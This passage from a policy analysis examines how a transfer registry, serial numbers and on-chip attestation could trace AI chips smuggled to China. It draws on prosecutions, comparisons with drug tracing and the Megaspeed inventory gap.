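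Location also affects which cases reach court. Each of the five US prosecutions has at least one defendant whom the authorities could arrest in the United States or who surrendered there. The same is true of the case in the Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, which concerns two people living in California and tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips. US prosecutors have more difficulty reaching smugglers who buy and resell entirely within Asia, where a server may also pass through several resellers.

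The cases are therefore good evidence that front companies can move large quantities of chips, but weak evidence that other intermediaries do not mix diverted chips with other chips. Smugglers who can send $510 million worth of servers to China in a few weeks through a front company have little reason to use a more complicated method. If better checks made front companies harder to use, some smugglers would probably turn to businesses with real customers.

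## What a transfer registry would record, and lose, when chips pass through resellers

A reseller with many honest customers can hide a diverted lot of chips only while nobody outside the firm knows which chips went to which customer. A transfer registry, a database of who owns each controlled chip and where it is, would give a government that knowledge. Bitcoin's ledger already records every transfer, but a chip registry would depend on owners to report each sale or move.

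### The notification proposal

Grunewald and Fist propose that BIS require a report when controlled chips change owner or location and a foreign party or place is involved. They drafted the rule as an addition to BIS's existing regulations and based it on a reporting duty for thermal imaging cameras. The owner before the transfer would have to report it, with a spreadsheet giving these details for each item:

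- the serial number, defined as the most tamper-resistant identifier that someone can inspect on the device
- the product name and export-control classification
- whether the item has been declared lost
- the name, address and telephone number of the new owner
- the same details for whoever owns or operates the new location
- the dates on which the transfer should begin and end

The owner would email BIS the spreadsheet and any purchase order, and BIS would keep the data in a database.

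Under these definitions, moving a server between two buildings of the same company counts as a change of location. A sale counts as a change of ownership even if the server stays where it is, but a loan or lease does not. A data centre could therefore lease its servers to another company for years without filing a report, as long as nobody moved them.

Grunewald and Fist describe the deadline as a month, but their draft text allows until the end of the month after the transfer. For a sale on 1 March, the seller would have until 30 April, 60 days later. The Malaysian front company's H100 chips left for China within weeks, so they could have arrived before BIS heard of the first sale. BIS could still have compared the reported serial numbers with those in any server found later.

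The draft also leaves out sales within the US between two US firms. In the Texas case, the chips allegedly went to US warehouses first, so the first reportable event might have been the export itself, which the smugglers would have had to report.

### Registration from the factory, and the duties in force

Convergence Analysis, an AI policy research group, examined a fuller scheme in *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, written before the 2024 US election. Chip companies would register each high-end chip when they made it, and owners would then report transfers. Registration at the factory would be easy to enforce, because NVIDIA and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market and the government would need to work with only two or three companies. It would also give BIS a list of every genuine serial number, so BIS could spot an invented one.

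Chips are least likely to be diverted at the factory. Grunewald and Fist think most smuggling happens after distributors have sold the chips, so a registry would depend on reports from the small and often foreign firms that buy from distributors. Convergence Analysis found no US precedent for enforcing such reporting when both parties to a sale are foreign. It thought the government would need to drastically expand the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to some goods made abroad with US technology.

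Grunewald and Fist, by contrast, believe that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could impose their version under its existing authority. A later BIS rule, from November 2026, supports their view. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule's licence exemption for US-headquartered companies applies only if the exporter, reexporter or transferor files reports. A Singaporean distributor that sells chips to an American company's local subsidiary would therefore seem to have to report the sale to BIS, even though the whole sale takes place in Singapore.

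The other reporting duties are narrower. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires applicants for licences to ship chips to China to state the total number of units they have shipped in the United States, without listing individual chips. A 2023 rule, summarized in *more products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, requires notice of exports of certain chips just below the restricted performance level. None of these duties requires anyone to track a chip through a series of resales. The November reports cover only sales that the bureau considers safe enough to exempt from licensing, so they would leave out the riskier buyers even if they listed every serial number.

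### One reseller and 1,000 chips

Suppose a reseller buys 600 chips from one distributor and 400 from another, all the same model, and sells them in lots of 100 to ten customers. Investigators later learn that one of these lots is in China.

If the registry records only quantities, the reseller works like a mixer. A tracer who used the poison rule would treat all ten customers as suspects, nine of them wrongly. The haircut rule would give each customer 10 percent of the suspicion, which is also the probability that a given customer bought the diverted lot, without other evidence.

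FIFO could help if investigators knew which distributor had supplied the diverted chips. If it was the distributor that supplied 600, and its chips arrived first, FIFO would trace them to the first six lots, and each of those customers would have a one in six chance of being the right one. Chips leave a warehouse in a physical order, unlike the coins in a Bitcoin transaction, so investigators could ask the staff whether they shipped the oldest stock first. If the staff instead took boxes from the front of the shelf, FIFO would probably identify the wrong customers.

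If the registry records the serial number of every chip in every lot, investigators need none of these rules. They can read one number, look it up and find the customer, even if the reseller pooled the chips in its warehouse and 99 of the 100 serial numbers are unreadable.

| What the registry records | What investigators learn about the lot in China |
|---|---|
| Quantities bought and sold | Ten possible customers, at 10 percent each |
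| Serial numbers of chips bought, quantities sold | The distributor, but still ten possible customers |
| Serial numbers of chips bought and sold | The customer |
| Serial numbers, but no report for the diverted lot | The reseller, which is still listed as the owner |

In the last case, the nine reported sales remove suspicion from nine customers, and the reseller has to explain where the remaining 100 chips went. An inspector could also ask to see those chips.

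The difference grows as chips pass through more resellers. If each of the ten customers was a reseller with ten customers buying equal amounts, a registry of quantities would leave 100 possible final buyers, each with a 1 percent chance of having a given chip, while a complete set of serial numbers would still identify the one who has it.

The customer named in the registry gives investigators a lead but may not be the smuggler. That customer may have sold the chips honestly to someone who diverted them, or thieves may have taken them. Investigators also need a serial number to look up. Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for export-controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, along with many photographs, but a seller can easily leave the serial number out of a photograph. A smuggler can also falsify the number.

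### When a consolidator combines shipments

Freight documents can omit details a registry needs, even when nobody lies. A consolidator typically gives each seller a house bill of lading, a receipt for that seller's goods. The carrier gives the consolidator one master bill for the combined load. The master bill usually names the consolidator as the shipper and its agent at the destination as the recipient.

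Suppose three sellers bring 40, 35 and 25 servers to a warehouse in Singapore. The master bill might describe them as 100 crates of computer equipment. If one of the servers turns up in China, an investigator who has only the master bill can put the probability that it came from each seller at 40, 35 and 25 percent, the same shares that the haircut method would give.

Amounts can sometimes show which seller supplied which buyer, as they can in a joint Bitcoin transaction. Suppose only one of three sellers brought 40 servers, the other two brought 60 between them, and the agent delivered 40 to one buyer and 60 to another. If no seller's servers were split between buyers, the seller of 40 must have supplied the buyer of 40, and the other two must have supplied the buyer of 60. But if three sellers each bring 40 servers and three buyers each receive 40, there are six possible matchings, and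 each seller is equally likely to have supplied each buyer.

The house bills still contain the detail, so an investigator can recover it if the consolidator kept them and the sellers described their goods truthfully. A consolidator is therefore more like a custodial mixer that keeps logs than like Tornado Cash. But the investigator may need a foreign government's help to get the bills, and a bill may give the number of crates without the serial numbers of the goods inside.

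A registry built on owners' reports would avoid part of this problem, because a consolidator handles goods without owning them. The seller could list the serial numbers and name the buyer before the crates reached the warehouse. Location reports would be more vulnerable, because an owner who copied the destination from the master bill would give BIS the address of the consolidator's agent instead of the data centre's. A registry should therefore require sellers to record serial numbers before consolidation and buyers to check them after the crates are separated.

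### Missing reports

A chip may be transferred four times, from its designer to a server maker, then to a distributor, a reseller and a final buyer. If each transfer independently has a 90 percent chance of being reported, the chance that the registry has all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent. About a third of such chains would therefore have at least one gap.

| Share of transfers reported | Complete chains of two transfers | Complete chains of four | Complete chains of six |
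|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 74% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 53% |
| 80% | 64% | 41% | 26% |

To have 95 percent of four-transfer chains complete, the registry would need reports of about 98.7 percent of transfers.

These figures understate how well a registry with serial numbers works, because an investigator can often trace a chip past a missing record. Suppose the registry is missing the distributor's sale to the reseller but has the reseller's sale to the final buyer. The chip's serial number appears in records from before and after the missing sale, so the investigator can see that the chip somehow passed from the distributor to the reseller. The investigator couldn't make this connection in a registry that records only quantities.

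An investigator who wants the final buyer's name needs only the report of the fourth transfer, which under the same assumptions exists 90 percent of the time. In another 9 percent of cases, that report is missing but the report of the third transfer exists, so the investigator can find the last reseller and ask who bought the chip. The reports therefore identify the final buyer, or the firm that sold to the final buyer, 99 percent of the time.

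The assumption of independence is too generous, though. Honest firms sometimes forget to report a transfer, while smugglers deliberately leave out diversions. Suppose there are 1,000 transfers, of which 50 are diversions. If nobody reports the diversions and honest firms forget 50 of the rest, the registry is 90 percent complete but contains no diversions. BIS couldn't use the reporting rate among honest firms to estimate how many diversions it was missing.

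Requiring buyers to confirm each transfer would reduce the gaps left when sellers forget to report. If each side independently forgot one time in ten, both reports would be missing for only 1 percent of transfers, and 96 percent of four-transfer chains would be complete. Confirmation would also stop a seller from naming a buyer who had never heard of the chips. It wouldn't help when the two sides were working together, as prosecutors say Supermicro insiders and executives of Company-1 were. Someone inside such a scheme could still report it, and Grunewald and Fist separately propose paying whistleblowers a share of any penalty, modelled on a securities-law programme that pays 10 to 30 percent.

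### Why a ledger loses less

A chip works just as well for its new owner if nobody reports the sale, so a transfer registry can miss resales. Bitcoin's ledger doesn't miss payments this way, except for transfers inside an exchange, because the recipient can't spend a payment until the network adds it to the ledger.

False reports also do more damage in a registry than in the Bitcoin ledger, which has no names to falsify. A registry exists mainly to record names and addresses, and the person who supplies them may be lying. Accurate reports can also mislead. If Janford Realtor had bought chips in its own name, a registry could have correctly listed it as their owner. Company-1's purchases could also have been listed correctly until the servers left for China.

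BIS would still learn something from such entries. It could add up a customer's purchases from every seller, which no single seller can do, and compare the total with the size of the customer's data centre. It could also look for several new companies at one address. Failing to report a sale would itself break export rules, so BIS could penalise the offender without first proving where the chips ended up. Grunewald and Fist expect even small foreign distributors to report, because BIS could impose heavy penalties, put offenders on a trade blacklist and advise NVIDIA to stop supplying them. But a front company that expects to exist for only a few months has much less to lose from these measures than a reseller with a lasting business.

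The reporting threshold creates another gap. Grunewald and Fist's draft requires reporting when an owner transfers more than 100 items in any three-month period, but it doesn't make clear whether this counts all of the owner's transfers or only those to one buyer. If it counts all transfers, the reseller with ten lots would have to report all 1,000 chips. If it counts each buyer separately, and each chip is one item, the reseller would have to report none, because each lot of 100 is one item short.

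The size of an item also matters. The draft applies to classification 4A090, which covers computers and electronic assemblies containing the controlled chips, so an item could be a single card or a server with eight chips. If BIS counted servers per buyer, three front companies could have split the Malaysian order of 2,400 chips into 100 servers each without any report. Setting up the two extra companies would have added a few thousand dollars each to a $120 million order.

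Many smugglers might not need to split their orders. In their estimate of the trade's size, Grunewald and Fist put a 95 percent chance on smugglers having used shell companies to buy fairly small numbers of chips from resellers in 2024. News reports suggested that the average Chinese vendor sold about 200 controlled chips a year, or 50 a quarter, which is half the threshold. The vendors' suppliers may have sold more, and the model allowed for vendors that sold 1,000 chips a month, so the rule would have caught some of this trade. BIS could lower the threshold, but it would then get more reports from the firms least equipped to write them.

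Splitting a payment on a blockchain tends to make it more conspicuous. The ledger records even the smallest payments, so the hundreds of tiny ones that Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues found near known thefts stood out. If a chip registry records only sales above a certain size, a smuggler can keep an order off the record by splitting it into small enough lots. Lawful small sales also go unrecorded, so a chip found with someone other than its registered owner isn't necessarily evidence of an offence. A reseller questioned about a missing chip could say it had sold the chip in a lot too small to report.

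### How the United States traces prescription drugs

The United States already has a system for tracing individual packages of prescription drugs. The Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 requires manufacturers to put a product code, a serial number, a lot number and an expiry date on each package, in print and in a barcode. When a manufacturer sells to a wholesaler, or a wholesaler to a pharmacy, the seller must send the buyer an electronic record of the packages. Everyone in the chain must be licensed or registered, and must investigate packages that look suspicious.

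Each firm keeps these records itself and must produce them when regulators ask. An investigator who finds a suspicious bottle can ask the manufacturer which firm it sold the bottle to, then ask that firm the same question, and so on down the chain. This is slower than looking up a serial number in a single government registry, but wholesalers don't have to give the government a running list of their customers.

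The system has taken more than a decade to introduce. Sellers at first exchanged records by lot. Package-level electronic tracing was due in November 2023, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put off enforcement for a year because many firms couldn't yet exchange data reliably. In 2024 it granted further exemptions, giving manufacturers that had started connecting their systems until May 2025, wholesalers until August 2025 and larger pharmacies until November 2025. Small pharmacies got until 27 November 2026.

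Some gaps are part of the design. Since November 2023, sellers have not had to pass on a package's full ownership history, so a pharmacy may know only the firm that sold it the drug. Tracing also stops when the pharmacy dispenses the drug to a patient. Wholesalers often scan the code on a sealed case and infer from the manufacturer's data which bottles are inside. If the factory packed the wrong bottle, every later record of that case is wrong until someone opens it. A chip registry would also have to rely on packing lists unless someone opened the crates.

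Forgery has been a problem too. The drug company Gilead sued distributors in 2021, accusing them of selling counterfeit bottles of its HIV medicines with documents that falsely traced the bottles back to Gilead. The case arose before package-level electronic records were required, so it is weak evidence of how well the current system works, but it illustrates why a buyer needs to check a seller's paperwork with the manufacturer.

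Chips should be easier to trace than drugs in some respects. They are far fewer and far more expensive, so scanning each one would cost little compared with its price. But the drug system operates within one country, among firms that US authorities can inspect and whose licences regulators can suspend. Even there, the smallest businesses got the most time to comply. A chip registry would most need reports from small resellers abroad, and they would probably be the last to join.

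### Cost and confidentiality

Grunewald and Fist expect the burden on sellers to be minor. Large sellers probably track most of the information already and could automate their reports, while small distributors handle few enough chips to fill in the spreadsheet by hand. This seems right for the reporting itself. Listing the serial numbers of 1,000 chips, worth tens of millions of dollars, would take a reseller perhaps a few days without a scanner.

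Grunewald and Fist also say that BIS could run the scheme without a larger budget. An ordinary database could hold the records, even with several transfers per server. If all of NVIDIA's $107.6 billion in quarterly data-centre revenue had come from servers at the price in the Earthmade transaction, about $280,000 each, it would have sold around 380,000 servers. Checking the records would cost much more, because someone has to telephone buyers, visit warehouses and chase missing reports. But Grunewald and Fist also describe BIS as short of staff and ask Congress to raise its budget from $191 million to $313 million. Without some of that increase, BIS would mostly use the registry to look up chips after somebody else had found them.

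The objection about confidentiality is harder to answer. The reports would reveal a reseller's customers and, through the purchase orders, probably its prices. Under the draft, only BIS would receive them, and US export control law already limits disclosure of what companies tell the agency in licence applications. But companies would send the reports as email attachments, which is not a secure way to share the locations of the world's most powerful chips. A secure website would be safer and would cost little.

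Foreign governments may object to the US government holding the list. Convergence Analysis expected substantial resistance from allies worried about American power and surveillance. In response to a related concern about innovation, it said that a registry restricts nothing by itself, but conceded that it would make later restrictions easier to impose, such as limits on a company's computing power. That gives a foreign data centre good reason to object even if BIS never leaks a record. BIS could meet part of the objection by leaving the records with the firms, as the drug system does, and asking for them only when a chip turns up in the wrong place. But it could then no longer add up a buyer's purchases across sellers, which is its best chance of noticing a front company before the chips are gone.

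## Relabelling: box labels, serial numbers and keys inside the chip

Investigators can find the right owner in a transfer registry only if they look up the right chip. A smuggler can change some identifying marks by editing a form or peeling off a sticker, but others are built into the silicon. How well relabelling hides a chip depends on which marks an investigator can read.

### Five layers of identification

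| Layer, weakest first | Who can read it | What stops matching if someone changes it | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs description | Customs officers, carriers and freight agents | The seller's invoice and the purchase order | Every mark on the goods |
| Box marking | Anyone who handles the box | The packing list | Everything inside the box |
| Serial-number sticker | Anyone who can see the card or board | The serial number stored electronically | The stored identifiers and the key |
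| Stored identifiers | Whoever operates the server | The sticker, and the identity that the key proves | The key |
| Secret key in the silicon | Nobody, though a verifier can test it | The maker's certificate for that chip | Perhaps the sticker and stored identifiers |

The customs description is weakest because the exporter writes it. US exporters must file shipment details electronically before the goods leave, and customs officers and BIS can see the filings. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests comparing shipping documents with the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's record of what arrived. It rates document checks low in effectiveness because people can forge documents. But a false description doesn't change the payments or the goods. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on authorising chips over mobile networks, notes that investigators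 in recent cases reconstructed the routes months or years later from shipping and payment records, with no information from the chips.

A box marking is only slightly better. The unmarked boxes in the Supermicro case would have hidden the servers only from people who didn't open them.

The serial-number sticker is the strongest mark that someone can read without switching the chip on, so it matters most in warehouses and ports. On an H100 card, it is on the rear plate, with a bar code for scanners (NVIDIA, 2023). Gong's workers allegedly replaced brand labels with ones bearing the invented name SANDKYAN, but replacing a brand label need not affect the serial number. If someone replaces the serial sticker, the new number will not match the one stored in the electronics.

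An operator can read the stored serial number with NVIDIA's monitoring software, or often through the server's management controller, a small separate computer for remote maintenance. NVIDIA's manual for the software states that the stored serial number matches the printed one. It also describes a second identifier, the UUID, which is not printed on any label. The difference matters for a registry because several chips on one board may share a board serial number, while each chip has its own UUID.

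NVIDIA calls both identifiers immutable, but an investigator who reads them on the owner's computer has to trust that computer to display them correctly. They are also only numbers, so anyone who has seen one can repeat it.

A secret key inside the chip is harder to imitate than a label or serial number because the chip can prove that it has the key without revealing it. Bitcoin users do the same when they sign payments. However, a Bitcoin key identifies whoever controls the coins, and each sale moves the coins to a new key. A chip's key stays in the chip through every sale, so it identifies the chip regardless of who owns it.

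### How a chip proves its identity

Attestation is a chip's cryptographic proof of its identity, made with the secret key. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's H100, describes most of the procedure:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it derives a second pair of keys for signing reports. It uses the first key to sign a certificate for the second pair.
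3. A verifier, which is a program run by whoever wants the proof, collects the chip's certificates. There are five, and each is vouched for by the next, up to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case the server supplies a false one, and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of the others.
4. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, the challenge.
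5. The chip returns a signed report containing the challenge and a set of measurements, which are short digital fingerprints of its firmware and settings.
6. The verifier checks the signature and the challenge, then compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.

If s is the secret reporting key, p the matching public key, n the challenge and m the measurements, the chip computes a signature σ = Sign(s, n, m). The verifier then computes Verify(p, n, m, σ), which is true only if σ was made with s for exactly this n and m. A recording of an earlier answer fails because it contains the earlier challenge instead of n. The challenge in the sample run in NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* has 64 hexadecimal digits, which allows 2²⁵⁶ values, so a verifier will practically never send the same one twice.

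For tracing, the signature and certificates matter more than the measurements, because a genuine chip can fail the measurement check. NVIDIA warns that some Hopper chips failed it after a repair that permanently switched off faulty memory channels, because older driver software didn't recognise the change. An investigator who saw only "attestation failed" might take such a chip for a counterfeit. NVIDIA's tools report the checks separately, so the investigator can see whether the signature was valid even if the measurements didn't match.

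According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, an attestation result includes the hardware model, an identifier for the individual device and the software versions, but not the owner, location or printed serial number. BIS would therefore need a table linking each device identifier to a serial number and a sale. NVIDIA is best placed to supply one because it makes the chips and keeps the sales records. The registry that Grunewald and Fist drafted would require the serial number but not the device identifier.

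Outsiders also have to take some of the design on trust. The H100 study found that NVIDIA's patents describe one processor on the chip as producing the report, while a company presentation names another. The difference doesn't matter to a verifier, but the researchers could not determine which processor it is because the hardware design is not public.

### What NVIDIA's chips support

NVIDIA introduced these features over several generations of chips.

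| Generation | Example | Identity and security features NVIDIA describes |
|---|---|---|
| Volta | V100 | Checks that its firmware is genuine |
| Ampere | A100 | Adds encrypted firmware and a way to revoke old firmware |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Adds a root of trust on the chip and attestation |
| Blackwell | B200, B300 | Attestation, with the same procedure as Hopper for a single chip |
| Vera Rubin | Rubin | Attestation, including through NVIDIA's fleet-monitoring service |

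According to NVIDIA, Hopper was the first generation with an on-chip root of trust, the protected hardware that the proof depends on. The 400 A100 chips that Janford Realtor allegedly exported are from the previous generation, Ampere. *GPU Claims* lists Ampere among the architectures its checks accept, so some Ampere chips may be able to attest, but an investigator shouldn't count on it. The H100, H200 and B300 chips in the other cases are recent enough to have the root of trust.

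NVIDIA developed attestation for confidential computing, a mode that keeps a cloud customer's data secret from the data centre's operator. The customer wants proof that the chip is genuine, and the operator wants to provide it to keep the customer. An export inspector, however, may be dealing with an owner who would prefer that the chip not respond.

NVIDIA's current attestation software also works on supported chips that aren't running in confidential computing mode. This makes routine checks more practical, since that mode needs particular Intel or AMD processors and a specially protected virtual machine, and many data centres don't use it. Other companies can run the check too. Intel offers a service that verifies H100 and B200 chips, although the chain of certificates still ends with NVIDIA (Intel, 2026).

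NVIDIA's free monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, can repeat the check every day. The owner installs a program on each server. The program sends the signed measurements to NVIDIA, which returns a pass or a fail. The service also monitors Hopper chips, but it offers attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so the owner of an H100 has to run the separate software.

The key identifies a chip only when someone queries it, and only if the chip has power and a connection to whoever is querying it. When NVIDIA presented the monitoring service in December 2025, it stressed that its chips have no hardware tracking technology and that customers choose whether to install the service. A smuggler's customer has no reason to install it.

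### Mixing, relabelling and moving a label

Mixing, relabelling and label transfer all separate a chip from its history, but different evidence exposes each. Suppose a reseller is meant to deliver two genuine servers, numbered 101 and 102, to a customer in Singapore, but sends 102 to China.

Mixing hides which interchangeable unit is which. If the reseller keeps no record of the serial numbers it ships, its papers don't show whether server 101 or 102 went to China. But unlike coins withdrawn from a mixer, both servers still have their true numbers, so an investigator who reads 102 on the server in China can infer that the one in Singapore is 101.

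Relabelling gives a false name to a unit that can still be distinguished from others. If server 102 is in China with a sticker reading 507, an investigator who looks up 507 finds either nothing or the history of some other server. A number copied from a genuine server is harder to detect than an invented one, because BIS would notice the duplicate only if both servers came to its attention. In either case the keys inside the chips are unchanged, so attestation still identifies the server as 102.

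Moving a genuine label to a dummy makes the record match the wrong object. If the sticker from machine 102 is on an empty replica in Singapore, an inspector who goes there finds a machine marked 102 where the registry places it. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared relabelled dummies like this for the Commerce Department's inspection.

| Operation | What an inspector finds in Singapore | Sticker on the server in China |
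|---|---|---|
| Mixing | One server, 101 | 102 |
| Relabelling | One server, 101 | 507 |
| Label transfer | Two machines, marked 101 and 102 | None, or a false one |

Mixing and relabelling leave the customer in Singapore visibly one server short. Label transfer hides the shortage. An inspection then does harm, because it appears to confirm a false record and gives BIS less reason to return.

The dummies in the Supermicro case did not work, so switching them on would have exposed them. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment runs and look for signs that someone has moved the labels. Inspectors would first check serial numbers as a quick screen, then confirm the result through attestation of a powered-on chip. Attestation would also expose a working machine with the wrong label, such as one with older, cheaper chips, because the model and device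 identifier in the signed report would not match the record.

This takes longer than reading stickers. A warehouse may lack the power and cooling to run hundreds of servers, and a buyer can plausibly say that its machines are awaiting installation. Inspectors could still pick a few and have them connected, which is enough to tell a server from a replica.

### Why a registry has to be tied to an object

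The Bitcoin ledger has no counterpart to label transfer. A coin is its ledger entry, so nobody can detach one from the other, and whoever can spend the entry has the coin. This protection ends when a token stands for something outside the ledger. If a company issued tokens for gold bars in a vault, the ledger could record every token sale accurately even if the vault were empty.

Like the gold tokens, each entry in a chip registry has to be tied to a particular physical object. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a registry of owners and locations as highly feasible and achievable in less than a year, which may be right for the database alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes giving every advanced chip a unique digital identity, or adding one physically during production. NVIDIA's recent chips already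 have one, so the remaining work is to record it in the registry and check it when chips change hands.

A server's serial number is not a good substitute, because data centres replace faulty chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at a US supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them per year. At that rate, and if failures are independent, the chance that an eight-chip server has at least one chip replaced in a year is 1 − 0.9955⁸, or about 3.5 percent. If a company had 1,000 such servers, a registry that listed only their original contents would be wrong about roughly 35 of them after a year, even without any smuggling. BIS would need repair reports to tell a replacement from a diversion.

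The number of parts in a server also helps investigators. NVIDIA's sample run covers eight chips and the four switches that connect them. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a network adapter, the ConnectX-9, that has its own certificate from the factory. If the server maker recorded which parts it installed together, an investigator could identify a server from any part that still worked. Giving the whole machine a new identity would require replacing many expensive components, including the chips that made it worth smuggling.

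### What a recovered chip can still prove

Chips only partly meet the condition that mixed units be interchangeable. Buyers will accept any H100, but a verifier who can examine two of them can tell them apart even when they perform identically.

The condition that nobody can later inspect a unit also fails, at least for chips from Hopper onwards. Relabelling can fool people who rely on labels, but a chip that investigators recover, or that responds to a challenge, can still be tied to its first sale if NVIDIA kept the record. From there, investigators can question each buyer in turn, as in the US drug-tracing system. A reseller may refuse to answer or have no records, but investigators still know which chip they are asking about and that the reseller no longer has it.

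A chip kept offline can't answer a challenge, so its key is no help unless someone recovers the chip. The key remains inside and can identify the chip if investigators obtain it years later. Serious damage may make this impossible, in which case investigators would have to rely on the sticker, if it is still there and genuine, or on other parts of the same server. A chip that doesn't answer may be in China, in a crate or in a scrapyard. An answer over the internet shows that the chip still works but not where it is, unless the verifier combines attestation with a location check, for example by timing the reply.

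The key may not withstand every attack. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) includes basic physical attacks among the threats that confidential computing should resist, but excludes sophisticated ones. That limit is reasonable for a cloud customer whose chips are in a guarded building, but less reassuring when the adversary owns the chip and can keep it for years. If someone copied a key, another device could identify itself as that chip, which would be a label transfer at the deepest layer. NVIDIA could revoke the certificate, but only after learning of the theft.

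Smugglers usually move chips in lots, so investigators don't need to recover every chip. A single one could lead them to the sale of the whole lot. Suppose each chip in a diverted lot of 100 has a 1 percent chance of ever reaching an investigator. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one chip does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If all 100 stay in a single data centre that no investigator can enter, the chances are not independent, and the probability could be close to zero.

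## Counting stock instead of following units

An investigator can learn that chips are missing without recovering any of them, by comparing how many a company received with how many it can account for. If R is the number of chips received, S the number that records show leaving and H the number on hand, the missing stock is

M = R − S − H

A distributor that has received 1,000 chips, invoiced 700 and kept 250 on its shelves is missing 50. This calculation works without serial numbers, but it doesn't show which chips are missing or where they went.

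A smuggler can bring M down to zero with false paperwork. If the distributor invents a sale of 50 chips to a firm in Thailand, S rises to 750 and nothing seems to be missing. The investigator then has to repeat the calculation for the Thai firm, which should have 50 more chips. The equation is most useful for a company that claims to run its chips itself, because S should then be close to zero. One of the two smuggling routes in Grunewald and Fist's model uses such a company. Smugglers set up a real cloud company abroad, buy chips in bulk and reexport some of them.

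Small errors in the large totals can also exceed the difference between those totals. If a firm with 10,000 chips miscounts by 2 percent, its count is off by 200 chips, worth $10 million at $50,000 each.

Anyone can do this sum exactly for Tornado Cash, because the totals are public even though the links between deposits and withdrawals are hidden. For chips, a serial number or a key can link a chip to its first sale, but R, S and H come from customs filings, invoices and warehouse counts, any of which may be wrong.

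### Megaspeed's missing chips

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out computing power, mostly from data centres in Malaysia. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips since it started in 2023, and that NVIDIA had catalogued servers and racks at its sites equivalent to about 86,000 chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an AI research group's estimate of total smuggling, quotes both figures. If Megaspeed sold none of its chips, then M = 136,000 − 0 − 86,000 = 50,000, or 37 percent of its imports.

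The import total comes from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), Cryptopolitan's summary of Bloomberg's investigation. The hardware was worth at least $4.6 billion, and more than half of it was from the Blackwell generation, then NVIDIA's newest. But NVIDIA's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips when they visited the data centres.

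These figures are not quite consistent. If more than half of the 136,000 chips were Blackwells, fewer than 68,000 were older models, so a catalogue of 86,000 should include at least 18,000 Blackwells. Perhaps "more than half" refers to value, the customs records missed some older chips, or the catalogue covered places other than the data centres. Some of these explanations would change the gap, so 50,000 is a rough figure.

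Megaspeed replied that it follows all applicable rules, including US export controls. NVIDIA stated in November 2025 that its visits had confirmed the chips were where they should be, and in December that it had identified "substantially" all of them. An NVIDIA official said the company had also inspected separate warehouses and that the hardware had not gone to China, but declined to say whether the stored chips made up the difference. If the warehouses held W chips that the catalogue left out, the missing stock is 50,000 − W.

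There are several possible innocent explanations:

- Megaspeed may not have installed the chips yet. A photo caption in The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) mentions that US workers found its orders still in boxes at a Malaysian technology park.
- It bought most of its chips in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a US permit system for the region was due to start. A company rushing to beat a deadline may well buy more than its data centres can hold.
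- Another batch arrived in November 2025, perhaps after NVIDIA's count.
- If Megaspeed moved chips from Malaysia to Indonesia, the customs records could include them twice.
- Affiliated companies may have some of the chips.

Storage is the most natural of these explanations, but it became less convincing with time. By December 2025 most of the Blackwells had been in the region for over six months, and a rental company earns nothing from chips in boxes. Storage would also be easy to prove by letting someone count the boxes and publish the result.

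NVIDIA may not have complete figures for R either. According to the Department of Justice (2026), Commerce investigators asked NVIDIA in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and NVIDIA put the company on its "no sell" list in June. If the customs records are right, Blackwells were still arriving five months later. They could have been late deliveries or have come from a server maker, since Epoch AI notes reports that Megaspeed also bought from a supplier called Aivres. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told Congress that he did not know or recall how many chips NVIDIA had sold to Megaspeed, or whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries. At a Senate hearing two days later, he said NVIDIA was still investigating affiliates it had learned of from recent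 reporting (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

BIS has acted against Megaspeed without publicly settling the count. Its agents visited the company with Singaporean officials in June 2025, and the Justice Department then took over the case as a criminal investigation. In November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the listing is not a finding that diversion took place. No charges were public by 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

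Huang has become more guarded. On 1 December he told House committees in a prepared statement that Megaspeed did not divert chips "to the best of my knowledge" (Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). On 3 December he told the Senate that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he wanted to get to the bottom of the recent reports.

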